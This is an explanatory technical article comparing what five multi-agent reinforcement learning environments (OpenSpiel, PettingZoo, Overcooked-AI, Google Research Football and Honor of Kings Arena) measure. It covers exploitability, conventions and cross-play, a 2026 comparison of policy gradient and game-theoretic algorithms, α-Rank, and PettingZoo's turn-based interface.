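# OpenSpiel, PettingZoo, Overcooked-AI, Google Research Football and Honor of Kings Arena: what each multi-agent environment measures

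## The five environments and the terms needed to compare them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error from rewards in an environment where each agent's result depends on what the others do. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and an environment is the software world in which it acts, most often a game. Environments take a lot of engineering to build, so researchers share them, which also lets one group run another group's training method on the same task. Five widely used environments are OpenSpiel, PettingZoo, Overcooked-AI, Google Research Football and Honor of Kings Arena.

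The five environments are different kinds of things, and a good score means something different in each. OpenSpiel and PettingZoo are collections of dozens of games, Overcooked-AI is a small cartoon kitchen, Google Research Football is a sports simulator, and Honor of Kings Arena is part of a commercial video game that its owner has opened to researchers.

### A game with three gestures

Rock-paper-scissors can introduce most of the terms. Two players choose a gesture at the same time. The winner receives 1, the loser receives −1, and a tie gives both 0. These numbers are rewards, and a learning agent tries to maximize their total. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The rule can involve chance, such as playing rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time, and scissors a quarter of the time.

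Suppose an agent plays many rounds against that policy. Paper scores 0.25 a round on average (it beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time), rock scores 0, and scissors scores −0.25. Trial and error will lead the agent to play paper every time. This is its best response, the policy that scores highest against a given fixed policy. But if the opponent is also learning, it will soon discover scissors, and paper will then lose every round even though the rules haven't changed. In *OpenSpiel*, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) treat this as the main challenge of the field: an agent cannot maximise its reward in isolation, because the course of the game also depends on every other player's policy.

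An agent that plays each gesture a third of the time averages zero against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it on average. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0, the half-rock policy 0.25, and "always paper" 1.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so their rewards always add up to zero. If both players instead received 1 when their gestures matched and 0 when they differed, it would be a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. If matching on rock gave 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, and matching on paper gave the reverse, both would still want to match but would disagree about which gesture to match on. This is a general-sum game, which has no constraint on how the players' rewards relate, so their interests may partly agree and partly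 conflict. Strictly, the definition includes the other two types, but in practice researchers reserve the term for games that are neither. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the plainer labels competitive, cooperative and mixed.

In the matching game, agents do equally well by matching on rock, paper or scissors. Each choice is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if all partners adopt it. Suppose one pair of agents trains together and settles on rock, while another pair, trained separately, settles on paper. Each agent is perfect in self-play, where it trains or is scored with copies of itself. In cross-play, researchers score separately trained agents by pairing them with each other, and a rock player paired with a paper player gets nothing. Neither agent's own training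 could have exposed this failure. A perfect self-play score is therefore no evidence of zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well with a partner never met in training.

### What an agent sees and how it learns

Partial observability means that an agent sees only part of the environment's state. In poker, for example, each player's cards are hidden from the others. Lanctot and colleagues show that a game with simultaneous moves can also be treated as a turn-based game with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, the first player could write a choice on a slip of paper and lay it face down before the second player does the same. The players now take turns, but the second player doesn't know which of the three choices the first has made, so the game is essentially unchanged.

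A player who can see the full state of a game may still not know what another player will do next. In Overcooked-AI, each cook sees the whole kitchen but has to guess whether its partner is heading for the onions or the plates.

As for learning, the algorithm that turns up most often around these environments is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. The teams behind PettingZoo, Overcooked-AI, Google Research Football and Honor of Kings Arena all trained agents with it. The agent first plays a batch of games with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates an advantage *A*, the amount by which that action did better or worse than the policy's average from the same position. The algorithm then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, with a brake on the size of the change. If *r* is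 an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ),

where "clip" holds *r* between the two limits and ε is a small number that the researcher chooses. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that turned out well and had a probability of 0.30. The algorithm gives no further credit for raising that probability beyond 0.36, so one lucky batch cannot swing the policy very far.

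This formula has no term for other agents. Plain PPO treats the other players as part of the surroundings, so if they are also learning, the surroundings change in the same way that made playing paper a bad choice.

### Two libraries and three single environments

DeepMind released OpenSpiel in 2019 as a library of games and algorithms for playing and analysing them. It started with a little over 20 games and now has more than 70. Most are board and card games, from tic-tac-toe to bridge, with some auctions and negotiation problems and a few one-player puzzles. OpenSpiel's catalogue, *Available games*, separates "pieces on a grid" from "agents on a grid". In chess the player is outside the grid and moves many pieces, while in Laser Tag, Markov Soccer or Cooperative Box-Pushing the agent is itself a figure on the board. Only this second, smaller group counts as grid worlds.

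PettingZoo is a different kind of library, whose main product is its interface: a fixed set of commands through which a learning program receives observations and rewards from a game and sends actions back. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains PettingZoo, presents it as a standard for such interfaces. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, also gathered 63 environments in six families, but the games have little in common. They include old Atari titles, chess, several kinds of poker, a grid world called Pursuit in which agents surround their prey, and a task called Multiwalker in which separately controlled robot legs carry a package together. The count of 63 is out of date, since the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pettingzoo* include warnings that one family, the particle games, will move to a separate package.

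Choosing between OpenSpiel and PettingZoo is therefore not a choice between two tests. Both contain chess, Go and backgammon. The Farama Foundation's *DeepMind OpenSpiel* page describes a wrapper, a thin layer of translating code, that makes every OpenSpiel game available through the PettingZoo interface. The foundation's *Third-Party Environments* list includes a version of Google Research Football that works the same way. Readers need to know which game the agents played to interpret a result "on PettingZoo".

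The other three are single environments, each with a definite task. Carroll, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley and Princeton built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a popular video game, and described it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for a shared reward. The environment has five kitchen maps, called layouts.

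Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) at Google Brain adapted an existing open-source football game to make *Google Research Football*. It has eleven players a side and the ordinary rules, including offside and yellow cards. By default, there is only one learning agent, which controls its team's active player (the one with the ball, when the team has it). A built-in bot, the rule-based opponent or teammate that comes with an environment, moves the rest of the team, and another runs the opposing side. Researchers can also have learning agents control several players, so anyone reading a football result described as "multi-agent" should check how many agents were learning.

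In Honor of Kings, a Tencent game with more than 100 million daily players, each side tries to destroy the other's defensive turrets and then the crystal in its base. In *Honor of Kings Arena*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) made available only the one-against-one mode and 20 of the game's more than 100 characters, or heroes. They left out the more popular team modes because cooperation between heroes would have made it harder to isolate transfer from one hero to another, which they wanted to study. The agent controls the target hero and plays against the opponent hero. Each pairing of target and opponent is a separate task, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 tasks.

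### Grid worlds, physics and control

A grid world is an environment in which agents occupy cells and time advances in steps. At each step an agent moves to a neighbouring cell, stays put, or acts on the cell in front of it. Grid worlds are useful for experiments because one can block a single cell and leave everything else alone, so a change in the score has only one candidate cause. They are also small enough to analyse. In Overcooked-AI, Carroll and colleagues could compute near-optimal joint plans for the two cooks, which give an idea of how much any pair could have scored.

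Even on a grid, control is not automatic. If two agents step into the same cell, the program has to decide who gets it. The rule it uses may favour whichever agent comes first in the list, and Terry and colleagues warn that such a rule is easy to write and hard to notice. A grid also leaves out a good deal, such as having to judge a bouncing ball or turn while running.

In a physics-based simulator, bodies have continuous positions and speeds, and the program computes their movement from moment to moment. Such a simulator can pose problems in which body control, passing and long-range tactics all matter at once, but its conditions are harder to control. A slightly different angle can turn a goal into a miss, and in the default mode of Google Research Football (Kurach et al.), the same shot from the same spot may end differently because the simulator adds randomness. Nobody can list all the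 states of a match, so there is no known best score to compare with. Google Research Football does offer researchers some control. In its deterministic mode, a fixed policy against a fixed opponent always produces the same match. Researchers can edit the starting positions and set the opposing bot's strength between 0 and 1, which changes its reaction time and decision making. The agent also chooses actions such as "short pass" or "sprint" instead of moving individual joints, so it doesn't control much of the physics directly.

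Neither label fits Honor of Kings Arena very well. Heroes move freely over a map in real time, but fights depend mostly on the game's arithmetic of health points, damage and waiting times between skills. Researchers have limited control over the environment, partly for legal reasons. Tencent supplies the engine in encrypted form under a non-commercial licence, so researchers can choose the heroes and redefine the rewards but cannot open the engine to change its rules. Kurach and colleagues cite similar restrictions in other environments as a reason for publishing their own code.

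The table below compares the five environments at their usual settings. In the Overcooked-AI column, a proxy human is a model trained to imitate recorded human play and used in tests in place of a person. In the last column, an Elo rating is an estimate of strength based on match results.

| | OpenSpiel | PettingZoo | Overcooked-AI | Google Research Football | Honor of Kings Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
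| Year and maker | 2019, DeepMind | 2020, University of Maryland and Swarm Labs; now Farama Foundation | 2019, UC Berkeley and Princeton | 2019, Google Brain | 2022, Tencent with university partners |
| Kind | Library of games and algorithms | Library of games and common interface | One grid world, five layouts | One physics-based 3D simulator | One commercial game engine |
| Players | Mostly 2; some games 1, or 10 and more | Varies; some games hold large crowds | 2 | 11 a side; learner controls 1 by default | 2 |
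| Payoff type | All three | All three, with more competitive than cooperative games | Common-payoff | Zero-sum between teams | Zero-sum in wins and losses |
| Turn-based or simultaneous | Both | Both | Simultaneous | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, one action every 133 milliseconds |
| Observations | Full or partial, by game | Full or partial, by game | Whole kitchen | Whole pitch, as screen pixels, a coarse map or 115 numbers | Partial; up to 491 numbers on heroes, soldiers and turrets |
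| Actions | The legal moves of the game | Discrete or continuous, by game | 6 | 19 | Three-part: button, target, direction |
| Usual opponent or partner | A computed best response | Whatever the user supplies | Proxy human or real person | Built-in bot | Built-in bot or trained models |
| Usual score | Exploitability | Total reward in the chosen game | Reward in 400 steps, at 20 per soup | Average goal difference over 3,000 steps | Win rate and Elo rating |
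| What changes between training and test | The opponent | Nothing, unless the user arranges it | The partner | Nothing, in the main benchmarks | The opponent hero or the target hero |

The payoff row describes the result of a match, which can differ from the reward an agent trains on. In football, a team gets 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, so goals are zero-sum. Because goals are rare early in training, Kurach and colleagues also offer a reward that adds 0.1 the first time the team brings the ball into each of ten zones nearer the opposing goal. Their description doesn't mention subtracting the same amount from the other team, so an agent training on this reward is no longer playing a strictly zero-sum game, although its test score is still the goal difference.

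### Four kinds of generalisation

The last row of the table matters most for interpreting scores. If nothing changes between training and test, a score measures the agent's skill at the task it practised; otherwise, it measures how well the agent generalises to whatever changed.

Carroll and colleagues designed Overcooked-AI to test generalisation to new partners. The game and the layout stay the same, but a person or a proxy human replaces the partner from training. They built the proxy human from a different set of recordings than the human model used in training, so that the partner would be new.

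Generalisation to new opponents can mean two things, and a policy could be robust in one sense but fragile in the other. It may mean playing the same game against a player with a different policy. OpenSpiel's exploitability measure covers every possible opponent of this kind by finding the worst one, at least in games small enough to compute it. In Honor of Kings Arena, Wei and colleagues use generalisation "across opponents" to mean facing a different opponent hero. The same rule-based bot may still control that hero, but its skills are different, so the agent meets new dangers as well as new behaviour.

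Of the five environments, only Honor of Kings Arena is designed to test whether an agent can generalise to controlling a new character. Wei and colleagues call this generalisation "across targets". The opponent stays the same, but the agent's own hero changes, and so does the effect of its actions. A button that healed with one hero may attack with another. They note that in most open environments, including Google Research Football, an action means the same thing whichever unit the agent controls.

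None of the five environments was designed mainly to test generalisation to new maps or starting states, though several have features that could help test it. Overcooked-AI has five layouts, but Carroll and colleagues fitted separate human models for each one, so the layouts serve as five different coordination problems rather than familiar and unfamiliar versions of one. Google Research Football includes 11 short practice scenarios that begin from different positions, such as a corner kick or an attacker facing an empty goal. Kurach and colleagues trained agents on each scenario in turn and did not hold any back for testing. Terry and colleagues describe Pursuit, one of PettingZoo's environments, as taking place on a randomly generated map, which at least varies the terrain. For PettingZoo as a whole, however, they list automatically generated environments to test generalisation as future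 work.

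## OpenSpiel: measuring how far play is from unbeatable

A policy's score depends on its opponent. The rock-paper-scissors policy described earlier, which plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, wins an average of 0.25 a game against someone who always plays scissors and loses an average of 0.25 against someone who always plays paper. The equal mix of the three gestures breaks even against both, so a tester would rank the half-rock policy above the equal mix after testing against the scissors player, but below it after testing against the paper player.

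OpenSpiel avoids this choice. If a program can list every position, legal move and final payoff in a game, it can also compute the opponent that would win the most against a given policy. How much this opponent wins depends only on the policy and the rules.

### Games as trees

Lanctot and colleagues build OpenSpiel on the extensive-form game, which represents a game as a tree whose branches are actions. A history is the sequence of actions from the start of the game to some point in the tree, and a terminal history ends the game. A utility function assigns each player a number at every terminal history. At every other history, one player acts. Dice rolls and card shuffles are the actions of an extra player, chance, whose probabilities are fixed.

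The description also has to specify what each player can't see. In Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with a deck of three cards, chance deals one card to each of two players, so there are six possible deals. A player who holds the queen doesn't know whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These two histories belong to the same information state, which is a set of histories that the acting player can't tell apart. A policy assigns probabilities to the legal actions at each information state, so it has to treat both histories alike, and the player can't choose to bet against the jack but fold to the king. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every information state contains a single history. This is also true of backgammon, since both players see the dice.

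Information states must also satisfy perfect recall, which means that two histories in which a player made different decisions never fall into the same information state for that player. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantees of exact algorithms depend on this property.

Only one player can act at each decision point in a game tree, so simultaneous moves have to be represented as turns, with the first player's move hidden from the second. In rock-paper-scissors, the first player acts at the root and creates three histories, R, P and S. The second player can't tell them apart, so they belong to one information state. The second player then picks a gesture, giving nine terminal histories. OpenSpiel can convert any simultaneous game in this way, with one turn per player. It also has a separate kind of node for simultaneous moves, partly because a program can sometimes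 solve such games by working backwards from the end, which does not work in general for games with hidden information. Terry and colleagues object that game trees suit reinforcement learning poorly, and they built PettingZoo on a different model.

### The worst possible opponent

Once a player's policy is fixed, that player's moves can be treated as chance events, so finding a best response becomes a single-player problem. A program can solve it by working backwards from the end of the game tree. At each of the responder's information states, it weights every history by the probability that chance and the fixed policy lead to it, calculates the average payoff of each action, and keeps the action with the highest average.

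For the half-rock policy there is only one information state, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on R, P and S. Paper's average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0 for rock and −0.25 for scissors, so the program chooses paper.

The general formula has to cover both seats, because in most games the player who moves first faces different decisions from the player who moves second. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' policies, *b*₁ a best response to π₂, *b*₂ a best response to π₁, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ the players' average payoffs. Each player's incentive to switch to a best response is

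δ₁ = *u*₁(*b*₁, π₂) − *u*₁(π₁, π₂) and δ₂ = *u*₂(π₁, *b*₂) − *u*₂(π₁, π₂).

Lanctot and colleagues call the sum of these incentives NashConv. In a two-player zero-sum game *u*₁(π₁, π₂) and *u*₂(π₁, π₂) add up to zero, so the subtracted terms cancel. Exploitability is half of what remains:

exploitability = ( *u*₁(*b*₁, π₂) + *u*₂(π₁, *b*₂) ) / 2.

If both players use the half-rock policy, this gives (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. If one of them changes to the equal mix, it gives (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125, and a reader can't tell from that number alone which player is weaker. NashConv is twice as large, so readers comparing publications should also check which quantity the researchers plotted. Lanctot and colleagues use NashConv for some of their curves and exploitability for others.

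The formula also removes any advantage that comes from a player's seat. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, perfect play on both sides gives the first player an average of about 0.667, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. An agent that averages 0.6 from the first seat against a perfect opponent may look strong, but it is doing worse than a perfect player would. The formula adds the values for the two seats, 0.667 and −0.667, which sum to zero.

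An exploitability of zero means that neither player can gain by changing policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, a player's equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. The value of the game is the average result when both sides play perfectly.

The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a policy that meets it may still fail to exploit a weak opponent. The equal mix breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. The best-response calculation also has full access to the policy's probabilities, whereas a real opponent would have to discover the weakness by playing and might never reach the part of the tree where it lies. Exploitability is also measured in each game's payoff units, so 0.2 in a poker game scored in chips has no fixed relation to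 0.2 in phantom tic-tac-toe.

### Seven algorithms on five large games

For years, researchers who wanted exact exploitability figures for deep-learning methods relied on very small games, most often Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with 936 information states. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) argue that games of this size test a different skill from the one large games require. This is plausible because in ten million training steps, an agent can visit each of Leduc's information states thousands of times and in effect memorise what to do there. In a game with 20 million information states, it cannot visit them all, so the neural network has to apply what it learned in some situations to others it has never met.

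The five games that Rudolph and colleagues chose have 6 million to 27 million information states, while the largest game in their list of earlier exact results has 24,576. One is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, with two five-sided dice for each player. The others are phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex on a three-by-three board, each under two sets of rules. In hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and in dark hex they don't see the opponent's pieces. A player who tries to use an occupied cell picks another one under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

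Many in the field would have doubted the result that Rudolph and colleagues expected. Since the mid-2010s, researchers had developed dozens of specialised algorithms for games with hidden information because they assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play fails there. These algorithms are based on three ideas from game theory.

In fictitious play, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. The latest policy may keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors, but in two-player zero-sum games the players' average policies approach an equilibrium. The double-oracle method keeps a list of policies for each player. It solves the smaller game in which players can only choose from their lists, adds each player's best response to that solution to their list, and solves again.

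Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) works on each information state separately. It records the regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current policy did, and then plays actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret. Suppose a CFR player starts with the equal mix and meets the half-rock policy. The equal mix earns 0, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. Only paper has positive regret, so the player plays paper in the next round. If the opponent is learning too, the regrets soon shift, and again the average policy approaches equilibrium.

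The study included three algorithms from these families: NFSP (fictitious play with neural networks), PSRO (a double-oracle method whose best responses come from reinforcement learning) and ESCHER (a neural version of CFR). It compared them with three generic policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy towards actions that earned more reward. These were PPO, PPG (a relative of PPO that trains in alternating phases) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which the team implemented as PPO with an added penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The seventh algorithm was R-NaD, a non-standard policy gradient method that DeepMind researchers had used to train an agent for the board game Stratego.

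The team had predicted the outcome, so they had reason to worry about tuning their favourite algorithms more carefully than the rest. They gave every algorithm the same network size and tuning procedure. For each combination of game and algorithm, they drew 50 random settings, varying most parameters between an eighth and eight times the default, and trained each with three random seeds, for 5,250 runs. They then retrained the five best settings for each combination with ten fresh seeds, another 1,750 runs, so that settings that had done well by luck would lose their advantage. Every run lasted ten million steps.

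The specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones. PPO, PPG and MMD reached the lowest exploitability overall, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO did poorly almost everywhere. One exception was classical dark hex, where several settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not with others.

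The table below gives some of the figures. The "value" is the first player's average result when both sides play perfectly. Exploitability is scaled so that 1 means a best response wins every game from both seats. Discounted CFR is a refined version of CFR that stores its entire policy in a table instead of a neural network. Its column shows exploitability after 512 passes over the game. For PSRO, the 10th percentile means that about one setting in ten did at least that well.

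| Game | Information states | Value to first player | Discounted CFR in a table | PSRO, 10th percentile | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex, classical | 6.07 million | 1.000 | under 0.000001 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Dark hex, abrupt | 27.33 million | 0.384 | 0.0010 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, classical | 5.99 million | 0.667 | 0.0004 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 23.31 million | 0.550 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
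| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.73 million | 0.018 | – | – | – |

PSRO's figures are surprising for a method with strong theoretical support, so the team tried giving each of its best responses up to 20 times as many training games. The results got worse, with 10th percentiles of 0.88 to 0.97, probably because training each policy for longer leaves time for fewer policies in a run of fixed length.

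For comparison, MMD's approximate exploitability after ten million steps was about 0.14 in classical phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. Both figures come from a check of the team's code against earlier work. Approximate exploitability uses a responder that may not be the best possible one, so true exploitability is the same or higher.

The generic methods beat versions of game-theoretic algorithms that learn with neural networks from sampled games. But when a program can store the whole policy in a table and sweep the entire tree, discounted CFR gets within a thousandth of perfect play, as its column shows, far closer than MMD came. (Tabular fictitious play did much less well, at 0.10 to 0.29 in three of the four board games.) So the study gives no reason to avoid game-theoretic methods in games of this size. Its results are relevant when a table won't fit, but applying them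 there means assuming that the ranking carries over to games too large to check.

Earlier researchers may have found ordinary policy gradients so weak partly because of one setting, the entropy coefficient, which controls how large a bonus an agent receives for keeping its choices random. In many one-player tasks a small bonus is enough, since there is no opponent to exploit predictable behaviour. In games with hidden information, opponents often exploit it. Averaged over the five games, Rudolph and colleagues obtained the lowest exploitability with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries, including OpenSpiel, are between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with these defaults would have been comparing a specialised method with a badly tuned version of PPO.

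Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established that their hypothesis is true. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although later researchers have proposed dozens of variants, especially of PSRO. Some algorithms may need longer training or settings far from the defaults, and preliminary experiments suggested that all seven would keep improving after ten million steps. Anyone who thinks a variant would do better can now test it on the same games with the same measure, without first obtaining the other side's agents.

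The team also played the trained agents against each other, and the agents ranked in much the same order as they did by exploitability. Exploitability also measures how far each agent is from perfect play. A tournament can show that PPO, PPG and MMD are about equally good, but not how close they are to unbeatable.

### Where exact measurement stops

Calculating exact exploitability requires covering the whole game, and the time and memory needed rise steeply as games get larger. On a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory, OpenSpiel's routine computed a best response in 5 seconds for Liar's Dice with one six-sided die each, and in 527 seconds with two four-sided dice each. It ran out of memory with two five-sided dice each, and in all four of the board games above.

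Rudolph and colleagues got further by listing each player's own possible sequences of moves instead of every history, which makes the description about a thousand times more compact. A policy becomes a vector *x* or *y* of probabilities over those sequences, and the average payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*, where *A* is a table of payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, *A* has three rows and three columns. Multiplying it by the half-rock policy gives the three numbers worked out earlier, 0, 0.25 and −0.25, and the best response is the move with the largest. For the big games, *A* would not fit in memory, so the program generates its entries as it needs them. This approach cut the calculation to 11 seconds for the dice game and under a minute for the board games. The team published the code as a package that works with OpenSpiel, but it covers only these five games, and its speed depends partly on their particular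 features, such as all bids being public in Liar's Dice.

Measuring this exactly remains far out of reach for full-size chess and Go. Researchers can train an attacker against a fixed policy and see how much it wins, but that gives only a lower bound on how much the policy can lose, since a failed attack could mean a strong policy or a weak attacker. *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) describes the library's version of AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games through self-play and search. To track its progress during training, the program plays it against a standard search algorithm at several levels of strength. These are chosen opponents, so the objection about the scissors player applies here too.

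A second limit is that agents can only choose from a finite set of actions. The formal definition assumes this, and the documentation of May 2026 still describes actions as integers between 0 and some maximum. An agent can choose move number 17, but it cannot turn a wheel by 12.4 degrees unless the designer first divides the range of angles into numbered options. A richer action format is one of the features the developers would like contributors to add. It would represent an action as a sequence of values, so that a program could read which piece moves and where it goes, rather than one arbitrary number for the combination.

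Faster computers will not remove the remaining limit, which is that the equilibrium guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three flip fair coins, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, with an average of 0 for everyone. If two of the players instead always choose heads, the third, still flipping a coin, pays 2 half of the time and so loses 1 a round on average. An equilibrium policy in a three-player zero-sum game can therefore lose on average when the other two players change together.

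### Two buttons and two conventions

Cooperative games raise a different difficulty. In the matching game, for example, two players each press button A or B, and both receive 1 if they press the same button and 0 if they don't.

If both players always press A, either one who switched to B would drop from 1 to 0, so neither has an incentive to change and NashConv is zero. The same holds if both always press B. Each convention is therefore an equilibrium, but an A player paired with a B player scores zero every time, which is the worst possible result.

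This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. If the players take their policies from different equilibria, the new pair is still in equilibrium and the result is still the value of the game, so it makes sense to call a single policy unbeatable. In the button game, the quality of a policy depends on the partner. NashConv is 2 for the mismatched pair, because each player could gain 1 by switching, but computing it only for the two original pairs doesn't reveal the problem.

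In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. They match half the time and receive 0.5 on average, and neither can improve on this alone. NashConv is zero here too, so it is the same for a pair that always succeeds and a pair that succeeds half the time. The random policy also has the best worst case. It earns 0.5 on average with any partner, whereas "always A" earns nothing with a partner who presses B. Applying the zero-sum standard of safety against every possible opponent would therefore favor random play, even though both players want the same thing.

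OpenSpiel includes cooperative games with this structure, such as Lewis signaling, in which a sender who knows a hidden fact picks a signal and a receiver acts on it. OpenSpiel's catalogue describes the game as a demonstration of conventions. These games pose the coordination problem, but the library's best-known measure does not show whether an agent could coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

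### Ranking agents with α-Rank

When exploitability is unavailable or unsuitable, researchers can still compare a fixed set of agents by playing them against each other. They usually summarize the results with Elo ratings, which assign each agent a single number. The difference between two agents' ratings predicts the result of a match between them. These predictions fail when results are intransitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" each beat one of the others and lose to one. Equal ratings would predict three even matches, but each match has a certain winner.

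OpenSpiel includes an alternative, α-Rank. It starts from a table of average payoffs between agents and imagines a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Now and then a different agent appears, and it tends to take over if it does better against the current one. The parameter α sets how strongly success affects the chance of taking over. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it over the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, so the three share the time equally. In OpenSpiel's documentation of this example, each scores 0.33 and ties for first place.

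The method also handles games with more than two players and games in which the seats differ, where it scores combinations of agents. In a three-player Kuhn poker example, the top combination holds 0.22 of the total score and the next 0.14. Lanctot and colleagues add that α-Rank stays computable in general games where rankings based on Nash equilibria do not.

However, an α-Rank score is relative to the agents in the table. The three single-gesture players share first place even though each has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Adding another agent to the table can change the existing agents' scores even if they play exactly as before. α-Rank solves the problem of circular results, but somebody still has to choose the opponents.

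### OpenSpiel in 2026

The games and core calculations are written in C++ for speed, but most researchers use them through Python. Many classic games, including hex and tic-tac-toe, also come in a version with hidden information. Chess has Kriegspiel, in which players can't see their opponent's pieces, and Go has phantom Go. Researchers can therefore add hidden information while keeping most of the other rules the same. OpenSpiel also includes mean-field games, in which one representative agent, such as a traveller, responds to the distribution of a whole crowd.

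The algorithms range from simple tree search to CFR, fictitious play and several kinds of deep reinforcement learning. The developers grade each game and algorithm by how thoroughly they have tested it, and attach warnings to a few, such as Quoridor and Reconnaissance Blind Chess, which have known faults. They aim for code that people can read and modify, so it runs somewhat slower than it could. They also note that their version of AlphaZero is not meant to reach superhuman strength in chess or Go.

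The release notes for OpenSpiel 1.6 (2025) list R-NaD as removed and the algorithms written for TensorFlow, an older machine-learning framework, as unmaintained. Repeating the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues with the library's own R-NaD code will therefore require an earlier version. The interfaces for the programming languages Go and Rust are also unmaintained.

OpenSpiel is still under active development. Google DeepMind's *Releases* describes versions 1.6.1 to 1.6.11, the last of which appeared in January 2026, as preparation for OpenSpiel 2.0. The maintainers are redesigning parts of the core interface as they prepare it. Researchers continue to use the library to develop learning algorithms and measure them against known solutions. Gambit, a separate package that computes exact or closely approximate equilibria, has a tutorial on using the two together, so that a user can solve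 a small game in Gambit and check whether a learning method in OpenSpiel reaches the same answer. OpenSpiel also supplies the rules and legal moves for some tournaments between language models, such as those in *Game Reasoning Arena* by Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025).

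## PettingZoo: one interface for many games

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games, which means running every algorithm on every game. In 2020 such comparisons were laborious in most of multi-agent learning because environments had their own commands for exchanging actions and rewards with algorithms. A researcher with ten algorithms and twenty environments might have to write as many as 200 pieces of connecting code, one for each pairing. Researchers don't need this code if every algorithm and environment uses the same commands.

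Terry and colleagues built PettingZoo because they saw the lack of a common interface as a main obstacle to progress. They modeled it on Gym, OpenAI's library for single agents, which had a few simple commands and more than 50 code bases built around them. They counted only five multi-agent learning libraries in meaningful use, including OpenSpiel. They argue that without a shared interface, researchers can't easily reuse each other's code, so they compare methods less thoroughly than they should.

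The PettingZoo paper also argues that a poor interface can distort scores by hiding mistakes about who moves first or which action earned a reward. The program doesn't crash and the agents still learn something, so the researcher has no obvious reason to look for a fault.

### One agent at a time

PettingZoo is based on the agent-environment cycle (AEC), in which agents act one after another. On its turn, an agent receives an observation and any reward it has earned since its last turn, then chooses an action. The environment updates its state and assigns rewards, which can go to any agent, not just the one that acted. The next-agent function then determines who acts next.

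The function ν(*s*, *i*, *a*, *j*) is the probability that agent *j* acts next after agent *i* has taken action *a* in state *s*. In chess, the next agent is always the other player. In Uno, a reverse card changes the direction of play, so the function has to depend on the card as well as the player. The function can also stop selecting agents that die during a game and start selecting new ones that appear.

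Like OpenSpiel, PettingZoo assigns random events to an extra player, which it calls the environment. In PettingZoo's code, however, the environment's step normally happens as part of the previous agent's step, so users don't have to handle it.

The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page explains that the standard command returns the total reward an agent has earned since it last acted. For example, if agent A's move earns it nothing, B's move costs A 1 point and C's move earns A 3 points, A receives a reward of 2 when its turn comes round again. A researcher can also read the rewards after each step and see the 0, −1 and 3 separately.

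### Simultaneous steps and game trees

Most multi-agent environments used a different model, the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). All agents submit their actions at the same time, and the environment then returns all their observations and rewards. This suits a team of robots, but in chess the player who isn't moving has to submit a dummy action every turn. If agents die or appear, the tables of actions and observations change size, and the learning code has to handle this. Each agent also receives its reward as a single sum, so in the example above A would receive 2 without being shown what B and C had contributed.

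OpenSpiel's game trees handle turns naturally, but each state includes the whole history of the game so that a program can go back and try another branch. Terry and colleagues consider this unworkable for Atari games, where each observation is a full screen of pixels. In the Farama Foundation's *AEC API*, the maintainers add that the formal definition of a game tree only allows rewards at the end, although learning often requires frequent rewards. They also object to making users sample and apply chance events, such as dice rolls, by hand, because this can lead to mistakes.

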